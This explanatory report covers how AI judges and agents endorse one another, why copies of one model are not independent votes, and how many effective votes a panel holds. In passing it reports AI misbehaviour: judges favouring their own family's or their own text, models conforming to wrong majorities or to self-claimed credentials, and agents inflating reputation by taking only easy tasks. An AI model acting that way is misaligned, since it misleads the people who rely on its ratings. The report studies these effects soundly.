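# Mutual endorsement and trust concentration among AI models and agents

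## Endorsements between AI systems and when agreement is evidence

AI systems increasingly judge one another's work. Most of them are large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, or agents, which combine such a model with software that lets it act over several steps, such as searching the web, running code or paying for a service. For example, one model grades another's essay, an agent rates another agent it hired, or a search assistant cites a page. Each of these acts is an endorsement, meaning any signal by which one AI system raises the standing of another system or its output, such as a vote, rating, citation, recommendation or judge's preference.

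People and programs use these signals to decide what to trust, which raises three problems. Endorsements may concentrate trust in a few sources. They may keep an error circulating after someone has corrected it. Many of the endorsers may also be the same model under different names, so it may be unclear how many independent judgments they represent.

### Where AI systems endorse one another

Reading thousands of free-form answers by hand is slow, so developers ask a model to grade them. Any single judge has its own biases, so they often use a panel of several. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) credits the idea of a panel to a 2024 proposal by Verga and colleagues, who replaced one large judge with several smaller models from separate model families (sets of models that share a developer or a base model) and combined their verdicts by vote.

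*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on diagnosing real inpatients at a public hospital in Johannesburg. An "LLM Jury" of three models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored the results. The jurors compared each diagnosis with one that specialists had agreed on, and the researchers calibrated the jurors' scores against those of human panels, so the scores did not depend on the jurors' judgment alone. But the ten tested models came from four companies, three of which also supplied the jurors.

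Agents can also vote on an answer, and sometimes every voter is the same model. In self-consistency, a developer samples several lines of reasoning from one model and pools their answers. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) counts this technique among the forerunners of voting between language models. The voters in self-consistency are copies, meaning agents that run on the same model weights (the numbers set during training), whatever their names, prompts or roles.

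Other systems combine models from different families. According to VentureBeat, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "LLM Council" sends a question to four models from four companies, has each evaluate the others' answers with the names removed, and then has a "chairman" model write the final reply. The search company Perplexity sells a similar product. Its launch notice on Product Hunt, *Model Council in Perplexity*, promotes a synthesizer that marks where three models agree and disagree "for a higher-confidence answer".

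Agent registers hold ratings between agents that may have had no earlier contact. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for such registers on blockchains. In this standard, a client agent assigns a task to a server agent and then posts feedback on that agent. An agent can be both a client and a server, so two agents can rate each other. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Each rating consists of a number and two free-form tags that name what the number measures, such as uptime or success rate. Reviewers can attach proof of payment, but don't have to. The register rejects ratings of an agent from its own controllers and operators. If a reviewer withdraws a rating, it stays visible but is flagged.

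Upvotes on agent forums are a simpler form of endorsement. Suppose an agent posts a repair for a software fault on a forum where other agents read and vote. Twenty of them upvote it, the site moves the post to the top, and the next agent with that fault finds it first. The vote count doesn't show how many of the twenty ran the repair.

Citations are especially easy to mistake for independent evidence. For example, a person might ask an AI search tool whether a herbal supplement is safe to take with a blood thinner. The tool answers yes and cites a web page that a language model wrote for a shop selling the supplement. The link looks to the reader like a second source supporting the answer, but the tool may only be repeating another model's guess.

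### From endorsements to trust scores

A trust score is a number computed from endorsements that others use to decide whom or what to rely on, such as an average rating or a judge panel's mean mark. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish reputation, the public and verifiable history of an agent's reliability, from trust, the private threshold that a delegator sets for a particular task. An agent with a high reputation can therefore still fall short of what a dangerous task requires. Under this distinction, a trust score belongs with reputation, and whoever uses it has to set the threshold.

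An agent's reputation score can determine how freely it operates. Tomašev and colleagues envisage capping transaction values and requiring oversight for agents with low reputations, while agents with high reputations work with little intervention. They also note that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. As an alternative to the single score, they consider a portfolio of signed credentials, which agents issue to one another for specific skills. *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on payments between agents, warns about buyers that turn a register's reputation score directly into a decision to pay, because the reputation mechanism doesn't limit the money at risk. A wrong score can do more harm in a payment system than on a forum, because it can empty an account.

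### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument that many endorsements should be worth more than one is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out, the theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority between two alternatives, exactly one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, which exceeds one half (competence), and that whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether any other voter is (independence). If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group, counting only odd sizes to avoid ties, and approaches certainty as the group grows.

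Take nine voters, each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least five of them are:

P = Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k) = 0.1715 + 0.2668 + 0.2668 + 0.1557 + 0.0404 ≈ 0.90

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of nine. A majority vote among nine mediocre judges is thus fairly reliable. The competence condition matters just as much. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives about 27%, so a single voter would do better than the panel.

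Later work relaxed some of the theorem's assumptions. Karge's survey of the literature includes a 1989 result by Owen and colleagues that allows voters to differ in ability as long as their average chance of being right stays above one half, and a 2001 result by List and Goodin that covers more than two alternatives. No version of the theorem helps when there is no correct answer. If nine models on a panel agree on a ranking of poems, their agreement shows what they prefer, but the theorem gives no reason to consider the ranking more accurate.

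### What copies do to the theorem

Copies of one model may not be independent voters, even if they never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a mistake to infer independence from a lack of communication. Secret ballots stop one vote from influencing another, but votes can still go wrong together through common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of looking at the problem. Copies have about as much in common as two voters can, because they have the same weights, and so the same training and the same gaps in what they learned. Random sampling, different prompts and different documents will make their answers vary, so nine copies do not necessarily amount to a single vote, but they are very unlikely to amount to nine independent votes.

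Suppose that the voters don't communicate and that four-fifths of the questions are fair, with each voter right on 85% of those. The remaining fifth mislead all the voters in the same way, and each voter is right on only 10% of them. Each voter is still right 70% of the time overall, as before. The table compares this group with fully independent voters and with copies that always give identical answers.

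| Number of voters | Majority right, independent voters | Majority right, shared traps | Majority right, identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% | 70% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% | 70% |

With shared traps, the panel's accuracy cannot exceed 80%, however many voters join, because extra voters only enlarge the wrong majority on the trap questions. Shared traps weaken unanimity as evidence even more. When nine independent voters all agree, they are right about 2,050 times for each time they are wrong. In the group with shared traps, a unanimous panel is right about 71% of the time, barely better than one voter alone, because a trap easily produces a unanimous wrong answer.

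Using judges from different developers removes one cause of shared errors but may leave others. For example, two unrelated models that read the same mistaken web page share its mistake. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) identifies Condorcet's reasoning as the intuition behind multi-model panels, but that reasoning applies only to the extent that the judges in a particular panel are independent. Their independence can be tested by measuring error correlation, the degree to which two systems are wrong on the same items more often than chance would predict.

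### Two routes to false consensus

Agents can also go wrong after giving their first answers. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term false consensus for agents that come to agree on a wrong conclusion and reinforce it. They distinguish two ways this can happen.

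Agreement can have a structural cause: agents that share a base model, a training heritage or a style of prompt can make the same errors. A designer who adds such agents for redundancy, assuming that an answer is more likely to be correct when several agree on it, gets less redundancy than expected. The trap questions above are an example, because the agents were wrong in the same way before any of them saw another's answer.

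The dynamic route is conformity, a model's tendency to change its answer towards that of its peers. Reid and colleagues attribute it to training that makes models agreeable to users, which also makes them agreeable to other agents. Suppose five agents discuss a question and the first two to speak give the wrong answer. The third had the right answer but switches after seeing two against it, so the fourth faces three. Each switch strengthens the apparent consensus for the next agent, and the five final votes contain little more information than the first two.

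An agent that changes its answer because a peer pointed to a decisive document is using discussion properly, not conforming in a harmful way. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs each agent's first answer, recorded before it sees any other, and the reasons the agents exchanged afterwards. If the agents already agreed on the error in their first answers, the cause was structural. If their first answers were mixed and they settled on the wrong one after discussion, conformity is the more likely explanation.

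The remedies also differ. Reid and colleagues recommend using a range of models and prompts to counter shared origin. To counter conformity, they suggest hiding the other agents' answers while each agent gives its first response, varying the order in which agents contribute, planting a dissenter, and shortening the history that each agent sees. Hiding answers does not help when every agent already has the same blind spot. A system can also have both problems, for instance when most copies of a model make the same initial mistake and then persuade the one copy that answered correctly to change its answer.

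### Measuring trust concentration

Influence can also become concentrated without any discussion. Karge points to work by Kahng and colleagues on voters who delegate their votes to neighbours they consider more capable. A few of these proxies may accumulate so much weight that the group loses the independence that made it wise. This is a form of trust concentration, in which a small share of sources holds most of the trust or attention.

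Two measures of concentration are common. The top share is the fraction held by the largest holder, or by the largest 1% or 10% of holders. The Gini coefficient, which economists mostly apply to incomes, describes the whole distribution in one number. Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) explains it as the expected gap between two randomly chosen members of a group, divided by twice the group's mean.

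Suppose five sources hold 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 endorsements. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between sources divided by twice the mean holding. Pairing every source with every source, including itself, gives 25 pairs whose gaps add up to 500, so the average gap is 20. The mean holding is also 20, so the Gini coefficient is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5. It would be 0 if each source held 20 endorsements and 0.8 if one source held all 100. The highest possible value for a group of n is 1 − 1/n, which comes close to 1 only in large groups, so comparing the raw Gini of a five-member panel with that of a register of thousands is a bad idea.

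Different distributions can also have the same Gini coefficient. Holdings of 45, 35, 20, 0 and 0 again give exactly 0.5, though the leader's share has dropped from 60% to 45% and two sources now have nothing. Our World in Data adds that the Gini coefficient responds less to changes at the very top than top shares do. The very top is often what matters when programs pick the first name on a list, so reporting both measures is sensible.

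Before calculating how concentrated trust is, analysts also need to decide what counts as one source. Five accounts with 20 endorsements each look equal, but if four of them run on the same model, that model holds 80% of the trust. Concentration does not prove that a system is faulty, because a good system should give most of the trust to a source that is much more accurate than the rest. It is a concern when accuracy does not explain it.

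### The order of work

A good first step in judging a system of AI endorsements is to check what each endorsement is based on: a test the endorser ran, a document it read, or only other endorsements it saw. The next step is to estimate how many independent opinions the endorsers represent. The rule that turns endorsements into scores is worth examining only after that, because even a careful formula will count 900 ratings from copies of one model as 900 opinions.

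Once the scores are available, the auditor can test whether trust concentrates and whether early endorsements attract later ones regardless of quality. To test persistence, the auditor can introduce a known error, or find one that has already spread, then correct it and see whether the endorsements change. Citations should be traced back to whoever first made the claim. The auditor should choose safeguards last, after learning which of these faults the system has.

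## Establishing what each endorsement rests on

Suppose three agents approve a software patch. One ran the test suite, one read the code, and one saw the other two approvals and added its own. An approval supports a claim only to the extent that the endorser would have been less likely to give it if the claim were false. For each approval after the first, an auditor has to judge this given the approvals already counted.

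### The likelihood-ratio test

If an endorser approves 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, then out of 100 of each it approves 100 claims, 80 of them true. For a claim that is as likely to be true as false, its approval therefore raises the chance that the claim is true from 50% to 80%, or from odds of 1:1 to 4:1. The number that multiplies the odds, 80% divided by 20%, is called the likelihood ratio.

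A second approval multiplies the odds again, but with different rates. What matters now is how often the second endorser approves among the claims that the first has already approved:

new odds = old odds × P(second approves | claim true, first approved) ÷ P(second approves | claim false, first approved)

If the second endorser is independent and equally accurate, its rates are still 80% and 20%, so the odds rise to 16:1 and confidence to 94%. An exact copy that receives the same input and answers without randomness approves everything the first one approved, true or false. Both of its rates are therefore 100%, the ratio is 1, and confidence stays at 80%.

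Most real cases lie between copying and independent judgment. An endorser that repeats the first verdict half the time and otherwise judges afresh will approve 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of the true claims that the first approved, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of the false ones. The ratio of 1.5 raises the odds that an approved claim is true from 4:1 to 6:1, a probability of 86%. The table also includes a reviewer that starts from the first verdict and catches half of the mistaken approvals.

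| Second endorser | Approves if claim is true | Approves if claim is false | Ratio | Confidence after both approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |
| Reviews the first verdict, catches half its mistaken approvals | 100% | 50% | 2 | 89% |
| Repeats the first verdict half the time | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Exact copy, same input | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |

It takes approvals from four of the half-repeaters to outweigh one from an independent endorser, but a half-repeater's objection counts as much as an independent endorser's. A half-repeater can reject a claim that the first endorser approved only when it judges afresh, so it rejects 10% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. An independent endorser's rejections have the same one-to-four ratio. A system that gives followers' approvals and objections the same reduced weight therefore loses some of its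 best evidence.

### Goldman on blind followers

Philosophers worked out this test for human experts. Goldman (2001), *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, considers a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman lists five sources of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He counts ratings and credentials as a form of agreement, because certifiers approve people who have mastered what the certifiers consider fundamental.

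He argues against the idea that every additional believer with some credibility should add some weight. He finds this idea in a 1981 model by Lehrer and Wagner, in which a person's opinion moves towards the opinion of anyone to whom they assign weight. His counterexample is a guru whose followers adopt every opinion the guru holds. The followers are as reliable as the guru, since they believe the same things, but a novice who has already heard the guru learns nothing from them. So an endorser with an excellent track record can still add nothing as a second opinion.

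The proof is short. Write X(H) for "X believes hypothesis H" and Y(H) for "Y believes H". The evidence from X alone has the ratio

P(X(H) | H) ÷ P(X(H) | not H)

and the evidence from both has the ratio

P(X(H) and Y(H) | H) ÷ P(X(H) and Y(H) | not H).

By the rules of probability, the second ratio equals the first multiplied by P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) ÷ P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H). If Y follows X blindly, both of those probabilities are 1, so the two ratios are equal. They are also equal if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, provided that Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when H is true. Goldman calls such a Y a non-discriminating reflector.

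Independence here is conditional on whether the claim is true. Two good judges will often agree simply because both tend to be right, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that one depends on the other. A novice needs some reason to believe that Y would have rejected H in at least some of the cases where X wrongly accepted it. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may bypass X altogether, like a second eyewitness or a second laboratory running its own experiment. Or Y may start from X's reasons, consider objections that X never thought of, and find that they fail. In the patch example, the agent that ran the tests took the first route. An agent that read a colleague's review and looked for flaws in its reasoning would have taken the second.

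A small group can therefore outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on one another. Goldman's example is that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, a novice would not have to side with the creationists.

In a footnote, Goldman considers what a novice should presume when they know nothing about how the experts are connected. The philosopher John Pollock had suggested to him that the novice may then presume the experts' opinions are independent of one another, and so just count how many agree. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field so often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third parties. The case against Pollock's presumption looks even stronger for language models, whose developers draw on much of the same public text. Anyone who presents several models' approvals as separate evidence should therefore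 have to show that the approvals are independent.

### Followers who choose whom to follow

David Coady thinks Goldman dismisses followers too quickly. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the dispute by Alves and Posselt, describes Coady's (2006) reply in *When experts disagree*. Someone may repeat whatever a certain meteorologist forecasts because they know the meteorologist's record. Such people may be poor forecasters but good judges of forecasters, so a novice who learns that several of them rely on this meteorologist has more reason to believe the forecast. Coady thinks Goldman is wrong to hold the probabilities fixed, because they measure what it is rational to believe on the evidence, and who defers to whom is part of the evidence. According to a review by Alexandra (2014), Coady's later book discusses the majority view among climate scientists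 as a case where the number of experts who hold a view might properly guide a layperson.

Suppose a source is either good, with the 80% and 20% rates used above, or useless, approving half of everything, and the novice considers both equally likely. The source's approval then raises the novice's confidence from 50% to only 65%. Now suppose a follower tests the source, repeats its verdicts if it passes, and otherwise stays silent. Good sources pass the test 90% of the time and useless ones 10%. When this follower repeats the approval, the novice's confidence rises to 77%. A second follower who tested the source separately raises it to just under 80%. More followers cannot raise it above 80%, because that is how confident the novice would be after the same approval from a source known to be good.

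Coady is therefore right that followers can add evidence, but his case meets Goldman's condition rather than refuting it. As long as the novice has doubts about the source, a follower who vets sources is more likely to repeat a true claim than a false one. The followers support the source, but none of them has checked its current answer. If a thousand agents adopt a search agent after trying it, a register should record their choice as evidence about the search agent, not as a thousand endorsements of everything it later returns.

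Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and rejected the principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing, at least among peers, meaning people with equal evidence and ability. She distinguishes two kinds of dependence. An autonomous follower assesses the source's reliability, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what they already believe, and Lackey holds that this follower's agreement adds support. A parrot does none of this, and she concedes that a parrot's agreement adds nothing. But she thinks this is because the parrot is irrational and so was never a peer, which explains the case without a special principle about dependence.

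Alves and Posselt illustrate partial dependence with two experts who separately come to a belief after reading the same new book. Each brings their own training to the reading, so hearing both is better than hearing one. The same could hold for two models that cite the same web page, if each would have noticed a different kind of mistake in it.

### Barnett on predictable agreement

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett (2019) defends the principle that Lackey rejects. He notes that her treatment of parrots works only if peers are defined as equally rational people. If they are defined as equally accurate people, a parrot is the peer of whoever it copies, but its agreement still adds nothing.

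Barnett's main counterexample involves no copying. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people go by the strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges a particular chicken female, and the millions judge it male. Barnett argues that an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely. The millions may all be perfectly rational, and each may have discovered the method alone, but once one of them has given a verdict, the onlooker can predict all the others.

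On this basis, he defines one opinion as completely dependent on another if someone who knew the set-up, but not the outcome, could be certain of the first after learning the second. Whether one caused the other doesn't matter. Two opinions are completely independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other, both when the claim is assumed true and when it is assumed false. If two independent thinkers are each right five times out of six, their agreement raises confidence in the claim from 83% to 96%.

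Barnett's account also covers a source that has already been vetted. If an onlooker does not know whether a student named Chad considers his neighbour Beth reliable, seeing Chad copy her answer is informative, because he might have chosen not to. Once the onlooker knows that Chad trusts Beth, his copying adds no evidence. His good opinion of Beth would support her answer just as much if he fell ill and missed the exam.

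Some of Barnett's smaller cases have direct counterparts in AI systems:

- Chad rolls a die, copies Beth unless it shows a six, and on a six writes the opposite of her answer. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not, but it carries no news about the question. Variation between endorsers is therefore no proof of independence, since it may be mere noise.
- Dawn asks three friends and adopts the majority view. She may be the most reliable of the four, yet she adds nothing once the other three answers are known. The "chairman" model in Karpathy's LLM Council would be in the same position if it only wrote up what most members had answered, and nobody should count it as a further vote.
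- Two people with complementary skills rarely make the same mistake. When they do agree, their agreement is worth more than that of two independent thinkers. Anyone assembling a panel of judges should want this.

Barnett adds that dependence belongs to particular opinions, not to the people who hold them. In his example, Chad copies Beth when she is most confident and otherwise works the problem himself, so his agreement is useful only when he has done the work. Applying a single discount to a pair of models ignores this variation, since they may share every error about medicine and none about arithmetic.

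### How far the argument carries for copies

The chicken case applies to copies that receive the same input and answer without randomness. Anyone who knows the set-up can predict that their verdicts will match, so they count as one endorser.

Most deployed copies differ in some way, however, and the philosophical argument doesn't determine how much a second copy's approval should then count. The simplest difference is random sampling. Rerunning a model averages out its random errors but not the errors it makes every time. Suppose a model approves 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If it approves the same claims on every run, a rerun adds no evidence and confidence stays at 80%. If instead each true claim has an 80% chance of approval on each run and each false claim a 20% chance, a rerun is as good as an independent endorser, and two approvals justify 94% confidence. The model's overall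 accuracy is the same in both cases, so a tester has to run it several times on claims whose answers are known to tell them apart.

If a developer makes one copy of a model a security reviewer and another a style reviewer, their approvals are separate evidence only to the extent that the different prompts or roles change which mistakes each copy catches. New input usually adds more separate evidence than a new role does. For example, a copy that runs the tests has a result that the other copies lacked. But if the model tends to misread a certain kind of test output, every copy that reads it may make the same mistake.

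Lackey's autonomous follower is harder to apply to copies of a model. A copy that reviews another copy's work can write a page of careful objections and then approve it. This looks like autonomy by Lackey's standard but may be complete dependence by Barnett's, because he allows for a student who double-checks every stolen answer and never changes one. Barnett's standard is more useful to an auditor, who can count how often a reviewing copy overturned a wrong approval but cannot easily tell whether the review was sincere. If the copy overturns half of the wrong approvals and leaves the right ones alone, its approval doubles the odds that the work is correct, as in the table above.

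Analysts can use a whole panel's measured errors to calculate its effective number of votes, which is the number of fully independent votes that would carry the same information.

### Endorsements that would have come anyway

An endorsement that doesn't repeat anyone else's can still be weak if the endorser favours the author. Suppose a judge approves half of its own side's claims outright and assesses the rest at the usual rates, approving 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. It then approves 90% of its side's true claims and 60% of the false ones, so its approval raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to only 60%. Its rejection of a claim from its own side is again as informative as an unbiased judge's, so it deserves full weight.

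Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias could explain the gap, but so could drug companies paying only for studies of drugs they already expected to do well. Research on language models has the same ambiguity, because a judge that gives high scores to models from its own family may be biased, or those models may be better.

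Partiality and dependence need separate checks, although writers often treat them together. In *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) argue that three ratings from one model family are not independent evidence, and that a judge from the same family as the model it scores is engaged in self-assessment. Three judges from one family may repeat one another's mistakes even when they have no stake in the essay they are scoring. Partiality can arise with a single judge, which may be lenient toward a model from its own family. The paper caps the reliability of such self-assessment at 0.70, but it sets the same cap for language-model judges in general, so the cap does not distinguish partial judges from others. The cap also rests partly on a measurement of how faithfully models report their own reasoning, which is a separate issue from whether they judge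 impartially.

### A model's own text

A model can favour a text because of the text itself, the model family that produced it, or just its label. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports the first kind of partiality. Laurito and colleagues (2025), writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, report a broader tendency, which they call AI–AI bias, for language models to favour communications written by language models over those written by people. The favoured text can come from another model, so this second finding is not about self-preference.

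Better quality could explain much of either preference. A model may write clearer prose than the person it is compared with, and a fair judge would then prefer the model's text. Another possible explanation is that training gives a model the same standards for writing and judging, so its own text almost automatically meets them. Comparing the model's choices with those of human readers on the same pairs helps to separate the two explanations. If people prefer the model's text by the same margin, bias isn't needed to explain the model's preference.

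Even a preference for text that really is better written may be a fault in some tasks. Suppose a shopping agent picks a kettle because it has the better-written description. Human readers may agree that the prose is better, but the agent's job was to choose a kettle. The quality of the writing is irrelevant to an endorsement of the product, and every seller who pays for model-written copy will benefit from the agent's preference.

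### A model's own family

The cleanest test of family favouritism is in *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which language models negotiate with one another in scenarios adapted from business-school courses. Eight judge models from six providers read the same transcripts with the negotiators' identities removed, counted each side's lies and scored its reputation from 0 to 100. The researchers then compared each judge's scores for a side in a negotiation with the other judges' scores for the same side, adjusting for how severe each judge was in general. Because every judge saw the same performance, differences in quality between model families cannot explain the results.

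The differences between how judges scored their own model family and how other judges scored it were small and inconsistent in direction. The GPT judges rated their own family's reputation 1.3 points higher than the other judges did, the Gemini judges 1.0 point higher and the Grok judge 0.2 points higher, while the Claude judge rated its own family 1.3 points lower. The GPT judges also recorded 0.063 more lies per message for their own family, while the Grok judge recorded 0.078 fewer and the Claude judge 0.034 fewer. The Gemini judges showed no detectable lean on lies. Removing all same-family scores hardly changed the rankings of the 13 negotiators. No model moved by more than two places, and the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings, which is 1 for an identical order, was 0.96 for reputation and 0.95 for lie rate.

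This is good evidence against a strong, general bias among those judges towards their own model families, but weaker evidence that family doesn't affect a particular ranking. No family supplied more than two of the eight judges, so the panel diluted any bias each judge had. The benchmark's main scores come from one judge per task, GPT-5 for lies and GPT-5.2 for reputation, which the researchers chose because they agreed best with two human annotators. The judge's bias could account for the order of two pairs of models. On reputation, GPT-5 scores 64.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 63.2, a gap smaller than the GPT judges' average bias towards their own family. On lies, GPT-5.2 does 2.2 percentage points worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the GPT judges' extra harshness towards GPT models averages about 6 points.

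The design also measures each judge against the other judges, so it would not detect a preference that all eight share, such as the one Laurito and colleagues describe.

In the human check, Claude Opus 4.5 was among the better judges of reputation, with a correlation of 0.69 with the annotators, but among the worse judges of lies, with a correlation of 0.25. Anyone weighing an endorsement therefore needs to know both which model gave it and how well that model does on the task in question.

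### A labelled group

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) held the content fixed and changed only the group names. They gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, drawn from nine sets, and showed them the same wrong answer from seven peers. One sentence in the instructions assigned the model to a group, and each peer's answer carried a group label. The groups were arbitrary blue and green teams, AI assistants and human participants, or the model's own family and GPT. Without labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time.

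| Grouping | Wrong peers share the model's label | Wrong peers carry the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green teams | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% (not significant) |
| Own family and GPT | 16.4% (not significant) | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Answer quality cannot explain these effects, since the answers were equally wrong under every label. Sharing a label has a modest positive effect, about three percentage points. The negative effect of an outsider label is larger, and it is largest when the team labels are meaningless.

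The evidence on model families is less firm than the paper's title suggests. The increase for a same-family majority was not statistically significant (p = 0.086), although it appeared in 10 of the 12 models. Soffer and colleagues attribute the non-significant result to one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which followed unlabelled peers far more than any other model did and became less compliant under every label. The effect is clearly significant without that model, but they excluded it after seeing the data. The outside family was also always GPT, so the discount may partly reflect what the models have learned about GPT.

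When a single peer gave the right answer but carried the other group's label, the models followed their own group's wrong majority more often, 21.4% of the time. A correct peer from their own group did not change how often they followed that majority. In a system that mixes vendors and shows their names, a correction from another vendor's model could therefore make models more likely to follow a wrong majority from their own vendor.

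Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the effect. They followed unlabelled peers 6.7% of the time, same-label peers 8.1% and other-label peers 5.6%, and neither difference from the unlabelled rate was significant. Small effects remained for the blue and green teams. Many systems skip such reasoning on routine ratings to save money, which leaves them the most exposed to the effect.

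Credentials influenced the models more than group membership did. Peers who were wrong persuaded the models 19.6% of the time when described as safety-aligned, and 6.2% of the time when described as lacking that status. A sensible agent would give some weight to a real credential, but these were only words in a prompt, which the models had no way to verify. An agent that can write its own description could claim the same credential.

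Since every majority in the experiment was wrong, the results do not show how labels affect the acceptance of correct answers. A model that discounts outsiders would presumably lose good advice along with bad. The experiment also tested the effect of identity labels, which *PieArena* had excluded by hiding the negotiators' identities. Removing names from what a judge reads protects against the influence of labels, but the judge may still recognise its own model family's style. Detecting that requires comparing its judgments with those of other judges on the same text.

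## Estimating how many independent opinions a group of models holds

An auditor who knows the basis for each endorsement must still estimate how many independent opinions the endorsers hold. The endorsers' past mistakes are the best guide, because those that have failed on the same questions before will probably do so again.

### From marked errors to effective votes

The standard calculation has four steps:

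1. Give all the models the same few hundred questions, with known correct answers and of the kind the panel will judge in practice.
2. Mark each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. For each pair of models, calculate the correlation between their marks, then average over all pairs. This average is ρ.
4. Calculate the effective number of votes from ρ and the number of models, k:

n_eff = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

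Suppose two judges each get 30 questions out of 100 wrong, and 18 of those questions are the same. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about nine. The correlation between their errors is (0.18 − 0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.43, so the two judges count as 2 ÷ 1.43 = 1.4 independent votes.

The formula comes from comparing variances. When k independent judges are each wrong with probability q, the share of wrong votes has a variance of q(1 − q) ÷ k. If each judge's errors have correlation ρ with those of each of the k − 1 others, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. The effective number of votes is the size of an independent panel whose share of wrong votes has the same variance. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's work on surveys, where five members of one household give a pollster less information than five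 strangers do.

As more judges join, n_eff approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.1, ten judges are equivalent to more than five independent votes, but no panel is equivalent to more than ten. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler derived this limit in 1985 for a decision-maker who consults experts with correlated errors.

The marks in step 2 have to record errors, not votes. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) applies the formula to the raw votes of five models and gets 1.6 independent evaluations. The same method would count five perfect models as a single evaluation, because they would agree on every package.

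An auditor who doesn't know the correct answers can still check how often the panel splits. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often independent advisers should disagree. If 20 of them are each right 90% of the time, at least two will vote on each side of about 61% of questions. A panel that splits much less often probably has correlated votes, although easy questions also produce few splits.

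### Correlation from a common leader

The simplest model of how agents influence one another has an opinion leader. Each agent copies the leader's answer with probability π and otherwise judges for itself. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, derives the resulting correlation for a leader who is exactly as accurate as the agents:

ρ = π²

If each agent copies the leader with probability π, two agents' votes are linked only when both copy, which happens with probability π × π. When each agent copies half the time, the correlation is 0.25, and the followers' votes are worth at most four independent votes, however many followers there are.

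| Chance of copying the leader | Correlation between followers | Most votes any number of followers can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 1.2 |

Occasional copying therefore does little harm, but the harm grows quickly as copying becomes more common. On a forum where agents read the top-ranked answer before they vote, that answer has the same effect as the leader. A site with thousands of voters could easily have fewer than four effective votes on a question.

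### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli applied the four steps to a panel of nine language models acting as judges. They came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each judge read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

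The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so together the judges were worth 2.18 independent votes (95% confidence interval 2.07 to 2.31). Adding more similar judges could raise this to at most 2.6. The estimate stabilized after 200 to 300 sentence pairs, so an auditor doesn't need a huge test set.

The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. To estimate how accurate a majority of independent judges would be, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for pairs that people found easy, middling and hard. A simulation then drew each judge's vote independently from those rates. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real one.

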